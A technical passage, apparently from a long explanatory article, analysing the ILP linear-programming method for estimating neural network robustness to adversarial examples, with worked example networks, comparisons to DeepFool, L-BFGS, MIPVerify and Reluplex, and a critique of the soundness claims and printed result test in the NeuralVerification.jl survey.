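This is also the basic step of DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced as a fast way to estimate robustness. The attack replaces the network with its first-order expansion at the current input and moves to the nearest point where the expansion predicts a different label. *DeepFool* mainly uses the ℓ₂ norm (ordinary straight-line distance), but it also gives the ℓ∞ version of the step, which is the formula above.

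DeepFool then runs the network at the new point and stops if the label has changed. Otherwise, it computes a new expansion there and takes another step. ILP keeps its original expansion and adds a constraint if the point is outside the region. On the example network, DeepFool would stop at (1, 1) after one step because the label there is already wrong, while ILP rejects that point and ends at (0.5, 1.5).

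For the network with one input, DeepFool's first step also reaches x = 2, where the true output is 0.5 and the label is still right. The slope there is −0.5, so the next step has length 0.5/0.5 = 1 and reaches x = 3, where the output is zero. DeepFool finds the nearest label change by crossing into the next region, while ILP returns "unknown". DeepFool often ends on the boundary between labels, as it does here, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

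Each DeepFool step is the shortest one from the current point, not from x₀, so the steps can add up to a longer route than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and say that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, although the perturbations it finds are small in practice. ILP is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation within its region. Neither method helps at (−3, −3), where the gradient is zero and DeepFool's formula would divide by zero.

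With more than two labels, DeepFool calculates |y₀|/‖g‖₁ for the gap between each wrong label's score and the current label's, then steps towards the label with the smallest result. This accounts for how quickly each gap closes as well as how large it is. Suppose one label trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 2, and another trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 6. Bastani and colleagues' rule would target the first because its score is higher, but the expansion gives an estimated distance of 1 for the first and only 0.5 for the second. An implementation of ILP could choose its target the same way as DeepFool.

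### Why a few constraints are usually enough

The loop never adds a sign constraint whose boundary is too far from x₀ for any of its solutions to cross. Every solution is at most ρ̂ from x₀, because tₖ never exceeds the full program's minimum. Within that distance, a pre-activation ẑ, as given by the region's formula, can change by at most ρ̂ times the ℓ₁ norm of its gradient. If this is less than the absolute value of ẑ at x₀, no solution can violate the sign constraint on ẑ.

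In the example, the pre-activation of h₁ is 4 at the reference input and its gradient is (1, 1). Within a distance of 1.5 it can change by at most 3, so h₁ cannot turn off. The pre-activation of h₂ is −0.5 and its gradient is (1, 0), so it can change by up to 1.5, which is enough to turn h₂ on. Ignoring constraints therefore works best when the nearest adversarial example is close and most pre-activations are far from zero.

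If a linear program has a minimum, some subset of its constraints, no larger than the number of variables, gives the same minimum. The example has three variables after substitution (x₁, x₂ and t), and the value 1.5 follows from three constraints: x₂ ≤ t, x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with t the limit is 785 constraints, however many ReLUs the network has. The loop may add more than this, because it isn't known in advance which constraints will determine the minimum.

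The shape of the regions helps too. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) counted the faces of linear regions, meaning the flat pieces of boundary that ReLUs contribute. A region can have as many faces as the network has ReLUs, and they constructed networks where this happens. But regions in the networks they tested typically had far fewer, both before and after training. They attribute this to the regions being small, so that the boundaries added by later layers rarely cross each other inside one.

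This finding supports the idea behind the loop, with two reservations. First, Fan and colleagues estimate the number of faces in high dimensions by sending random lines out from a point inside the region and recording which boundaries they hit, which can miss small faces. Second, "few" means few relative to the number of ReLUs. A bounded region needs at least one more face than there are input coordinates, which for MNIST would again be 785.

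Croce and colleagues report that many of a region's constraints can hold with equality at the solution, which makes it hard to identify the neighboring region. This suggests that the loop won't always finish after adding a few constraints, but their experiments use the ℓ₂ norm and regions away from the original image, so the result may not carry over to ILP directly.

### Restarting from the previous solution

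The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, does not have to start from nothing in each round when a program is solved several times. It moves between corners of the feasible set, and at the best corner it also produces a proof that no lower value is possible. It obtains this proof by multiplying some of the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up.

In the first round of the example, summing x₁ ≤ t and x₂ ≤ t gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2t. Since x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, t must be at least 1. This proof remains valid after x₁ ≤ 0.5 is added to the program, because the old constraints still hold, but the solution (1, 1) is no longer feasible. The solver can find a feasible corner again by replacing x₁ ≤ t with x₁ ≤ 0.5 in the proof. Summing x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ t gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ t + 0.5, so t must be at least 1.5. The three constraints used in this proof meet at the new solution (0.5, 1.5).

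A variant called the dual simplex method carries out these exchanges, known as pivots. The textbook section *Adding New Variables or Constraints* shows why it suits this situation, using an example whose optimal solution is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5 changes nothing, because the sum is already 6. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7 makes the solution infeasible, and one pivot leads to the new optimum. If the enlarged program has no solution, the method detects this during pivoting, and ILP returns "unknown".

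According to its documentation, the commercial solver Gurobi can restart from the previous solution (a "warm start") after a constraint is added. It generally has to start from scratch when the coefficients of existing constraints change. Methods that move between regions change these coefficients, because switching a ReLU changes δ in the equality z = δẑ. The previous solution is then less useful. *Efficient LP warmstarting for linear modifications of the constraint matrix* (Derval, Miftari and colleagues, 2025) develops restart methods for programs whose coefficients change in a regular way. ILP does not need these methods because it keeps δ fixed.

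The survey's code adds each constraint to the existing model and calls the solver again, so the solver can use warm starts if it supports them. Bastani and colleagues attribute their speed-up to leaving constraints out and do not mention warm starts.

### Running times in 2016

Bastani and colleagues measured the loop's speedup on LeNet, a small convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. Computing ρ̂ for one image took about 1.5 seconds with the loop and more than two minutes without it. They describe the loop as an order of magnitude faster, but these times imply a factor of at least 80. Processing the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set one after another would take about four hours with the loop and about two weeks without it.

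With the loop, ILP took about as long as the baseline, an earlier optimisation-based attack. DeepFool was faster still. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 110 milliseconds per image for a LeNet network on MNIST. The comparison is rough because the networks and computers were different and DeepFool minimised the ℓ₂ distance.

Bastani and colleagues also ran ILP on a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. They don't report how long this network takes without the loop, so the only evidence for the factor of 80 comes from LeNet. Liu and colleagues' code can solve the program with or without the loop, but they mention the speed-up only as a claim from the original paper.

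## Why one linear region gives an incomplete answer

ILP solves its linear program exactly, but the program covers only the inputs in one linear region. The estimate ρ̂ can therefore be larger than the true robustness ρ, but never smaller. This means a user can rely on ILP's answer when it is that the network does not tolerate a given perturbation size, but the opposite answer may be wrong.

### Why the estimate is never too small

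Let A be the set of all wrongly labelled inputs and R the linear region containing the reference input x₀. The true robustness ρ is the smallest distance from x₀ to a point of A. The proof that ρ̂ ≥ ρ has two steps.

First, every point that satisfies the full linear program belongs to A. Fixing one branch for each ReLU only removes points from the exact encoding, so the program's values for any remaining point, including the final scores, are the ones the network computes. A target label that has the highest score in the program therefore also has it in the network.

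ILP minimises the distance over points in both A and R. These points all lie in A, so the smallest distance among them, ρ̂, cannot be less than the smallest distance over all of A. If A and R have no point in common, ρ̂ is infinite by the usual convention and the inequality still holds. The two distances are equal when a nearest adversarial example lies in R.

The proof counts a tie between two labels as a wrong label, which matches the strict inequality that Liu and colleagues use to define acceptable outputs. ILP's solution is usually a tie, because ILP minimises the distance and only requires the target label's score to be at least as high as the correct label's. Inputs just past the tie usually have the wrong label, so the distance is right even if the network assigns the correct label at the tie itself. But a network with the output |x − 1|, which two ReLUs can produce, reaches zero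 at x = 1 without going below it. From the reference input 0, ILP would return x = 1, which is an adversarial example only if the network assigns the wrong label to ties.

Digital images raise a related problem because their pixels take whole-number values, while the solver can return fractions. Bastani and colleagues report that rounding ILP's solution to a valid MNIST image often produces an image that the network labels correctly. When they generate images for further training, they therefore require the target label's score to exceed every other score by at least 3. This margin makes the result more robust to rounding but increases the distance. In the example network from the previous sections, where y is the correct label's lead, a margin of 0.1 would move the solution from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 1.6).

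### A nearer adversarial example across the boundary

For the example network and the reference input (0, 0), ILP returns (0.5, 1.5) and the estimate ρ̂ = 1.5. This point is on the boundary x₁ = 0.5, where h₂ switches on. On the other side of the boundary, the output is

y = 6 − (x₁ + x₂ + 4) − 2(x₁ − 0.5) = 3 − 3x₁ − x₂.

Raising x₁ now lowers y three times as fast as before. If neither coordinate changes by more than t, the lowest possible value of this formula is 3 − 4t, which reaches zero at t = 0.75. This happens at the input (0.75, 0.75), where h₁ = 5.5, h₂ = 0.25 and y = 6 − 5.5 − 0.5 = 0. The other ReLU, h₁, can switch off only if x₁ + x₂ falls to −4, which requires changing at least one coordinate by 2 or more, so no other region can contain a nearer adversarial example. The true robustness is therefore 0.75, half of ILP's estimate.

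| Input | Distance from (0, 0) | Output of the network | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | ILP's final solution |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | First solution, rejected |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 | Nearest adversarial example |

Running the network on rejected solutions would lower the estimate to 1, which is still a third too high. It also helps only if ILP rejects something. Consider a network with the output

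y = 6 − h₁ − 20h₄, where h₄ = max(−x₁ − 0.2, 0).

At (0, 0), h₄ is off and y is again 2. The first solve returns (1, 1), which satisfies every sign constraint, so the loop ends after one round with ρ̂ = 1. If x₁ decreases instead, h₄ switches on at x₁ = −0.2 and y drops steeply. At (−0.3, 0.3), h₁ is 4, h₄ is 0.1 and y is 0, so ρ is 0.3.

ρ̂ can exceed ρ by an arbitrarily large factor. If h₄ switches on at x₁ = −0.01 and has weight −200 instead of −20, the nearest adversarial example is at (−0.02, 0.02), but ρ̂ is still 1. Dividing ρ̂ by a fixed safety factor therefore cannot give a guaranteed lower bound on ρ for every network.

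### When ILP returns "unknown"

A region may contain no adversarial example. For example, suppose we add one ReLU to the example network, h₃ = max(x₂ − 1, 0), which is off at the reference input. This adds the constraint x₂ ≤ 1 to the region. Since x₁ ≤ 0.5 as well, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5, but a wrong label requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. ILP rejects (1, 1) in the first round and (0.5, 1.5) in the second. The third linear program has no solution, so ILP returns "unknown".

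This happens even if h₃ has an output weight of zero. In that case the enlarged network gives the same output as the original for every input, and its true robustness is still 0.75. ILP nevertheless returns 1.5 for one and "unknown" for the other. Its answer therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function that the network computes. (A non-zero weight would leave ρ at 0.75 too, because h₃ is off at every input within that distance.)

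Under the survey's definition, a complete solver never returns "unknown", so this example shows that ILP is incomplete. The answer also doesn't indicate whether the network labels every input in the box correctly. ILP returns "unknown" for a box of radius 0.5, where the network does, and for a box of radius 1, where it does not.

Liu and colleagues mark ILP as incomplete in their survey because it considers only one linear segment of the network, the same reason given in the original paper.

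### When "holds" is wrong

The true robustness ρ determines whether the property holds in a box of any radius ε. It holds if ρ > ε, and otherwise the box contains an adversarial example that violates it. MIPVerify uses integer variables to cover every activation pattern and computes ρ itself, so either conclusion is correct when drawn from its result.

ILP can compare only its estimate ρ̂ with the radius ε. If ρ̂ ≤ ε, then the true robustness ρ is also at most ε, and the property is violated. But if ρ̂ > ε, ρ may be on either side of ε, so the comparison does not show whether the property holds.

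In the example network, the rule would wrongly return "holds" for a radius of 1, because ρ̂ = 1.5 exceeds 1. The input (0.8, 0.8) is inside the box, but the network misclassifies it, since h₁ = 5.6, h₂ = 0.3 and y = 6 − 5.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

In this case, ILP has shown only that the network correctly labels every input that lies in both the box and the linear region, which means inputs with x₁ between −1 and 0.5. The linear program contains no information about the remaining quarter of the box, where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.

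The survey's implementation already handles an equivalent situation correctly. Its linear program for ILP does not require x to lie in the box. The solver finds (0.5, 1.5), and the code returns "holds" because this point is outside the box. If we add the box constraints −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 to the program, the constraints x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 contradict each other, and the code returns "unknown". Both versions show only that the part of the box inside the region contains no adversarial example, so both should return "unknown".

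For a box with equal sides, ILP's possible results therefore justify the following answers:

| Result of the linear program | What follows | Justified answer |
|---|---|---|
| A point inside the box | The box contains an adversarial example | Violated |
| A point outside the box | No adversarial example for the target label in the part of the box inside the region | Unknown |
| No solution | No adversarial example for the target label anywhere in the region | Unknown |

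Running the network on rejected solutions can turn some of these "unknown" answers into correct "violated" ones. At radius 1, the rejected input (1, 1) is in the box and has the wrong label. At radius 0.8, (1, 1) is outside the box, so it doesn't show a violation there, although (0.8, 0.8) still violates the property.

### The conflict over the word "sound"

Liu and colleagues call every method in their survey sound, including ILP, which would mean that a "holds" from ILP is always correct. SISL, a Stanford laboratory, hosts NeuralVerification.jl, the software package that accompanies the survey. SISL's *Solvers*, a page in the package's documentation, repeats the claim, describing ILP as "Sound but not complete".

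Bastani and colleagues instead describe ρ̂ as an approximation that is never smaller than ρ. The two descriptions are incompatible if ILP returns "holds" whenever ρ̂ exceeds the radius, because an estimate that may be too large cannot guarantee that a box is safe. The input (0.8, 0.8) shows that Bastani and colleagues' description is correct.

The confusion may come from two uses of the word "over-approximation". Liu and colleagues use it mainly for sets. A method that computes too large a set of possible outputs can find apparent failures at too small a radius, so the radius it certifies is never too large, and a "holds" result is reliable. Bastani and colleagues use the word for a number, the distance, which is too large because they search too small a set of inputs. In their survey, Liu and colleagues note that fixing the activation pattern gives constraints that represent only a subset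 of the original ones, but they do not say what this means for soundness.

Describing ILP as sound but incomplete can mislead readers who know the usual meaning of those terms. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) writes that incomplete algorithms are "typically sound", meaning that they report that a property holds only if it does. A reader who knows this convention would trust ILP when it reports "holds" and might suspect a false alarm when it reports "violated". For ILP, "violated" should be the result to trust, and "holds" the one that might be wrong.

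ILP is sound if it returns "unknown" whenever its solution lies outside the box, because it then never returns "holds" and so can't return it wrongly. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound in the same trivial sense, though ILP can also find real violations. To justify returning "holds", ILP would also need to check that the rest of the box is safe, for example by confirming that the whole box lies inside the linear region.

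So ILP's "violated" is reliable when the point it found lies in the box, subject to the caveats about ties and rounding. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that point. This is an advantage because König notes that the correct answer to a verification problem is generally not known beforehand and that even state-of-the-art verifiers sometimes disagree.

The survey's code for ILP loses this advantage because it returns a status and a distance but not the input. According to SISL's *Problem Definitions*, the package has another result type that includes the counterexample, and NSVerify uses it. ILP's code already stores the input in a variable, so returning it would take very little work.

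### The printed result test

The survey's listing for ILP has a separate problem in the function that turns the solution into an answer. The function returns "holds" only if every coordinate has changed by at least the radius, when one such coordinate should be enough, and it reports the smallest change instead of the largest.

On the example network with radius 1, the function receives the point (0.5, 1.5). The first coordinate has changed by less than 1, so it returns "violated" with a disturbance of 0.5. The verdict is correct, because (0.8, 0.8) violates the property, but (0.5, 1.5) doesn't justify it, because that point lies outside the box. The returned disturbance is also wrong. It is smaller than the true robustness of 0.75, so it isn't even an upper bound.

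A small change to the network makes the verdict false. Let the output be

y = 6 − h₁ + h₂.

With h₂ off, the formula is still 2 − x₁ − x₂, so ILP goes through the same two rounds and ends at (0.5, 1.5). With h₂ on, the formula is now

y = 6 − (x₁ + x₂ + 4) + (x₁ − 0.5) = 1.5 − x₂,

and a wrong label requires x₂ ≥ 1.5. The true robustness is therefore 1.5, and ILP's estimate is exact. Every input in the box of radius 1 has the right label. The printed function nevertheless returns "violated" with a disturbance of 0.5. This means that the code can fail even where the method succeeds, and that its "violated" is not reliable either. (The rejected input (1, 1) has the output 0.5 in this network and is labelled correctly, which is why an implementation has to run the network on a rejected solution before using it.)

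The function can wrongly return "holds" even if it requires every coordinate to exceed the radius. In the network with h₄, ILP returns (1, 1). Both changes exceed a radius of 0.5, so the function returns "holds" with a disturbance of 1, although the nearest adversarial example is 0.3 away. The table compares the answers for the three networks.

| Output | Radius | ρ | ρ̂ | Correct answer | Rule "ρ̂ exceeds the radius" | Printed function |
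|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 − h₁ − 2h₂ | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Violated | Holds | Violated, 0.5 |
| 6 − h₁ + h₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Holds | Holds | Violated, 0.5 |
| 6 − h₁ − 20h₄ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | Violated | Holds | Holds, 1 |

ILP's solution lies outside the box in all three cases, so the only answer it justifies is "unknown".

The function also returns the wrong answer when the nearest adversarial example is on the edge of the box. If the output is 6 − h₁, the nearest adversarial example is (1, 1), and ILP finds it. With radius 1, both changes equal the radius, and the function returns "holds". But the box includes its edge, so (1, 1) is in it and the property does not hold.

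For images, the printed test would tend to return "violated" far too often. If the solution leaves even one pixel unchanged, the smallest change is zero, so the function would return "violated" with a disturbance of 0 for any positive radius, however far the solution is from the original image.

The repaired function should report the largest change instead of the smallest, return "violated" if no coordinate has changed by more than its radius, and return "unknown" otherwise. The listing comes from the October 2020 version of the survey. To test an installed copy of the package, one can run it on the network 6 − h₁ + h₂, for which it should report a disturbance of 1.5.

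Intelligent Control Lab's *ModelVerification.jl* describes a newer toolbox as an extension and improvement of NeuralVerification.jl. The lab's *Existing Implementations* (2024) lists nine methods, including MIPVerify and Reluplex, but not ILP.

### Boxes with unequal sides

So far the box has had the same radius in every direction. The survey's code for ILP also accepts boxes whose radius varies by direction, which makes sense when the inputs are different physical quantities. For such a box, even a test that correctly determines whether ILP's point is inside the box can miss an adversarial example in ILP's own linear region.

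If x₁ in the original example network can change by at most 0.1 and x₂ by at most 2, ILP still returns (0.5, 1.5), because it minimises the largest change regardless of these limits. That point changes x₁ by more than 0.1, so it is outside the limits. But (0.1, 1.9) is within the limits and inside the linear region. Its output is 2 − 0.1 − 1.9 = 0, so it violates the property even though it is further from the reference input in the ℓ∞ norm than ILP's solution.

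Comparing distances can also produce the opposite error, where a property that holds is reported as violated. Liu and colleagues state that the property is violated if the maximum allowable disturbance is smaller than the greatest distance from x₀ to any point of the input set. Suppose x₁ may change by 0.1 and x₂ by 1. The greatest distance is 1, which is more than ρ = 0.75, so the property counts as violated under this rule. But y is at least 2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.9 throughout the box, so the property holds. The rule works for a box with equal sides because such a box contains every point within the greatest distance of x₀.

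One remedy is to add the box's limits to the linear program, which makes any solution a valid counterexample. The other is to divide each change by the radius allowed for that coordinate and minimise the largest ratio. If that ratio is at most 1, the point is inside the box. Either way, the linear program searches only one region, so if it finds no counterexample in the box, the answer is still "unknown".

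### Searching for only one wrong label

Bastani and colleagues search only for inputs given the label that scores second-highest at the reference input. This shortcut is a second source of overestimation, unrelated to linear regions, because an input with another wrong label may be nearer.

If ρ̂ₗ is the distance that ILP finds for the wrong label ℓ, and s is the label with the second-highest score, then

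ρ ≤ min ρ̂ₗ ≤ ρ̂ₛ,

where the minimum is over all wrong labels. The first inequality comes from staying in one region, and the second comes from choosing one label.

Adding a third label to the example network isolates the second effect. The correct label leads the first wrong label by y = 6 − h₁ − 2h₂, as before, and leads the new label by h₅ − 6, where h₅ = max(4x₁ − 2x₂ + 9, 0). At (0, 0) these leads are 2 and 3, so the first wrong label has the second-highest score, and ILP with the shortcut searches only for an input that receives that label. It again returns (0.5, 1.5), where the new label trails the correct one by 2 and so does not affect the result.

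Inside the region, the lead over the new label is 3 + 4x₁ − 2x₂. This lead starts out larger than the lead over the other label, but changing each coordinate by t can reduce it by 6t, so it reaches zero at t = 0.5. The resulting input, (−0.5, 0.5), lies in the same linear region as the reference input. A search that considered both labels would have found this input and returned the true robustness.

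| Search | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| ILP, label with the second-highest score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ILP, every wrong label | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| True robustness | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The whole error comes from the restriction to one region when there are two labels, and from the shortcut when there are three. On a real network, both can cause error in the same estimate.

MIPVerify's search function takes the target as an argument, and the method covers every linear region, so any difference between the distances for two targets comes from the labels alone.

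Removing the shortcut is simple but increases the running time. At about 1.5 seconds per program, nine programs would take 13.5 seconds per MNIST image, or about 37 hours for the 10,000 test images instead of four hours. Much of this work may be avoidable, because the distance in ILP's first round is a lower bound on ρ̂ₗ. For a single pair of labels, this distance is the lead divided by the ℓ₁ norm of its gradient. In the example, it is 2/2 = 1 for the first wrong label and 3/6 = 0.5 for the new one. An implementation could start with the label that has the smallest bound, obtain 0.5, and skip the other label because its distance must be at least 1.

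The program for each label could also be less strict. Bastani and colleagues require the target's score to be at least as high as every other score, but it only needs to be at least as high as the correct label's. Dropping the comparisons with other wrong labels can lower the estimate for a given target but never raise it. Every point found is still an adversarial example, because if a third label scores higher than the target, the input is still wrongly labelled.

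With the survey's implementation, a user has to set up nine separate problems for a ten-label classifier, one for each incorrect label. A single "violated" result disproves robustness if it comes with a counterexample in the input box. Proving robustness would require a reliable "holds" result for all nine problems, and ILP alone cannot provide that for any of them.

Both sources of error also affect summary statistics. Bastani and colleagues report the share of test images whose robustness is at most some threshold. Since ρ̂ is never below ρ, replacing ρ with ρ̂ can only remove images from this count, so the share is either correct or too low. They also report the average distance among the counted images, which can be too high or too low. Suppose the threshold is 20 and two images have true distances of 4 and 16, which average 10. If ILP finds 4 and 22, the second image is no longer counted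 and the average falls to 4, even though neither estimate was too low.

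## What the method measured on trained networks

Bastani and colleagues designed ILP to compare whole networks, so they combined the distances for individual images into two statistics for each network, adversarial frequency and adversarial severity. They estimated both for a digit classifier and a photograph classifier. Liu and colleagues later ran ILP on three other benchmarks for their survey. None of these experiments measured how far the estimate ρ̂ lies above the true robustness ρ.

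### Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

Both figures depend on a threshold ε, beyond which an adversarial example is too far away to matter. The adversarial frequency is the probability that a randomly drawn input has an adversarial example within the threshold:

φ(ε) = P(ρ(x₀) ≤ ε).

The adversarial severity is the average distance for the inputs that do:

μ(ε) = E[ρ(x₀) | ρ(x₀) ≤ ε].

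In practice, the frequency φ is the share of test images with ρ ≤ ε, and the severity μ is the mean of ρ over those images. A smaller μ is worse, because it means the adversarial examples are closer. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important of the two. A later summary of their work, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, uses frequency alone.

ILP uses ρ̂ instead of ρ, and because ρ̂ is never below ρ, the frequency is biased downwards. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not this bias.

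Because of this bias, when two methods can only overestimate distances, the higher frequency estimate must be closer to the true value, provided that the adversarial examples behind it are genuine. Severity estimates can't be compared this way because they can err in either direction.

### LeNet on MNIST

The first experiment used LeNet, with ReLUs in place of its original sigmoid units, and a threshold of 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Bastani and colleagues compared ILP with the L-BFGS attack, which Szegedy and colleagues had used when they first described adversarial examples. That attack looks for a change r that minimises

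loss(x₀ + r, ℓ) + c‖r‖∞,

where the loss is small when the network gives the target label ℓ, and the constant c sets how much the size of the change matters. The attack can leave the linear region of x₀, but it has no guarantee of finding the nearest adversarial example anywhere. Both methods aimed for the label with the second-highest score.

ILP gave a frequency of 7.15% (715 of the 10,000 test images), and the L-BFGS attack gave 1.32% (132 images). The severities were similar, at 12.4 pixel values for ILP and 11.9 for L-BFGS. By the rule above, ILP's frequency is the better estimate, although the comparison doesn't show how many images both methods missed.

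The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because ILP may not have kept pixel values within the valid range. Bastani and colleagues describe the L-BFGS attack as box-constrained, meaning that each variable has to stay within limits, but their formulas for ILP include no limits on pixel values. Much of an MNIST image is black, so a method that can push pixels below 0 has more ways to change the label. If their implementation of ILP allowed this, some of the 715 adversarial examples are not valid images.

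The second detail is rounding to whole pixel values, which can undo an adversarial example. For fine-tuning, Bastani and colleagues guarded against this with a margin of 3 for ILP but only 0.15 for the L-BFGS attack, which found far fewer adversarial examples with a larger margin. Rounding still undid 8.3% of the adversarial examples for the MNIST training set. Bastani and colleagues don't say whether they used either margin when they measured the frequencies. A margin makes adversarial examples harder to find, so applying it to only one method would distort the comparison.

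The signed gradient method, with every pixel shifted by 20, found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images and four among the 60,000 training images, so the paper's table omits it. The method could not have provided a severity anyway, because all its examples lie at distance 20.

This result is hard to reconcile with ILP's 715 images. When only two labels are plausible, the signed gradient points in the same direction as the solution to ILP's first linear program. That solution is never further from the image than ρ̂, so for all 715 images the region's affine formula predicts a label change within a distance of 20 in roughly this direction. Yet the signed gradient method found a label change for almost none of them. Perhaps the network stops following the formula before the step reaches distance 20, or the two implementations treated the pixel limits differently.

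### Fine-tuning and overfitting to an attack

A common way to make a network more robust is to train it further on adversarial examples. Bastani and colleagues objected that earlier researchers often measured the improvement with the same algorithm that had produced the training examples. The network might have learned to resist that algorithm's examples while staying just as vulnerable to others, which they called overfitting.

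"Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints" reports fine-tuning LeNet in two ways, once with examples from the L-BFGS attack and once with examples from ILP. Each round of fine-tuning computed adversarial examples for the original training images, added them to the training set and continued training at a reduced learning rate. Every network was then measured with both methods.

| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, ILP | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, ILP |
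|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| ILP examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| ILP examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

After two rounds with L-BFGS examples, the frequency fell by 25% when measured with the L-BFGS attack but by only 2.5% when measured with ILP. Bastani and colleagues concluded that this network had overfitted. After two rounds with ILP examples, the frequency fell by 30% when measured with ILP and by 15% when measured with the L-BFGS attack, so the improvement carried over to a method not used in training.

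By the paper's own standard, the more reliable figure for the second network is the 15%, a fall from 132 images to 112. The 30% is less reliable because it comes from measuring a network with the same algorithm that produced its training examples. Fine-tuning can also move the boundaries of the linear regions, which could raise the estimate ρ̂ without raising the true value ρ.

ILP's training examples had a margin 20 times as large as the L-BFGS examples, and Bastani and colleagues report that small margins led to smaller improvements in robustness. Some of the difference between the two networks may therefore come from the margin rather than from how each method searches. The table also gives only one network per row, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

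According to ILP, severity got slightly worse in the second network, falling from 12.4 to 11.7, although the network had fewer adversarial examples. This can happen when fine-tuning mainly removes the more distant ones. The figures would be the same if 212 images with an average distance of about 14 were no longer counted and nothing else had changed. Severity alone is therefore a poor guide when the frequency also changes.

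### A larger network on CIFAR-10

Bastani and colleagues also applied ILP to a 23-layer network-in-network classifier for CIFAR-10, where it took 10 to 15 seconds per image. They fine-tuned the network for one round with examples that ILP generated.

| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 91.31% | 90.35% |
| Adversarial frequency, ILP | 61.5% | 59.6% |
| Adversarial severity, ILP | 2.82 | 3.88 |

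The network was far less robust than LeNet, and fine-tuning helped only a little. It lowered the frequency by 1.9 percentage points but also lowered accuracy by about one point. The average distance rose by more than a third but was still below 4 pixel values. Bastani and colleagues concluded that large networks would need new techniques. They report no L-BFGS figures for this network, so their results don't show whether the improvement carries over to another attack.

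The original network's frequency is probably a considerable underestimate. Where ILP found an adversarial example within the threshold of 20, the average distance was only 2.82, so the remaining 38.5% of images probably can't all tolerate changes of 20. More likely, many of their linear regions contain no adversarial example with the target label, or only a distant one. LeNet's results don't show this pattern, since its average distance of 12.4 is much closer to the threshold.

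### The survey's benchmarks

Liu and colleagues ran their own implementation of ILP alongside other verification methods. Their smallest benchmark was a toy network with two hidden layers of two units each. They worked out its function by hand and used each method to check simple bounds on the output over a small interval. ILP returned "holds" in 0.0006 seconds. All the other methods they ran gave the same answer, including the complete methods NSVerify and MIPVerify.

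This is the only ILP result in the survey that a reader can check against a complete method. It was correct, but the task was easy. ILP's answer of "holds" would be justified if the whole interval lay in one linear region, but the survey does not report whether it did. This example also could not reveal the error in the printed result test, because with only one input coordinate, the smallest and largest coordinate changes are the same.

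The MNIST benchmark was more demanding. It used three networks with two, four and six hidden layers, 25 images and two radii, 0.02 and 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This gave 150 properties, each with a time limit of 2,500 seconds. The ILP version compared the correct digit only with the next digit up. For an image of a 4, it tested whether 4 scored higher than 5 throughout the box, but not whether the network might answer 9.

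The survey presents these results as graphs of running time and of the "true positive rate", which is the share of true properties for which a method returned "holds". Its text gives no separate figures for ILP. The rate helps in judging methods that raise false alarms, but it does not penalise ILP's characteristic error of returning "holds" for a violated property, so a program that always returned "holds" would score 100%.

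The third benchmark was ACAS, an aircraft collision avoidance network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The property to verify was that the network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. Liu and colleagues fixed three of the inputs to make the problem easier. ILP returned "unknown" after 0.013 seconds, while the complete method Reluplex returned "holds" after about 49 minutes.

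ILP's answer was therefore not wrong, but it did not help prove the property. ConvDual, an incomplete method that over-approximates the network's outputs, confirmed the property in less than a millisecond. Unlike ILP's restriction, over-approximation is suited to proving that a property holds.

### How far attack distances lie from exact distances

No published study appears to have measured the gap between ρ̂ and ρ on a realistic trained network. Several studies have measured the same kind of gap for other attacks, which also return upper bounds on ρ, but none tests ILP.

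In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises a combination of distance and a penalty for not reaching the target label. Reluplex can determine whether a box of a given radius around an input contains an adversarial example. Starting from the attack's distance, they repeated this test with different radii until they knew the minimum adversarial distance to within 0.001, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units, and they tried ten images with nine target labels each.

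Under the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of these 90 cases. In those 38, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average reduction per case was 11.6%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result. The finished cases were probably the easier ones, since the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063.

Carlini and colleagues traced the large errors to gradient descent, which sometimes initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled on a more distant one. When they first moved the image slightly towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. ILP avoids this problem within the region it searches, but it cannot search outside that region.

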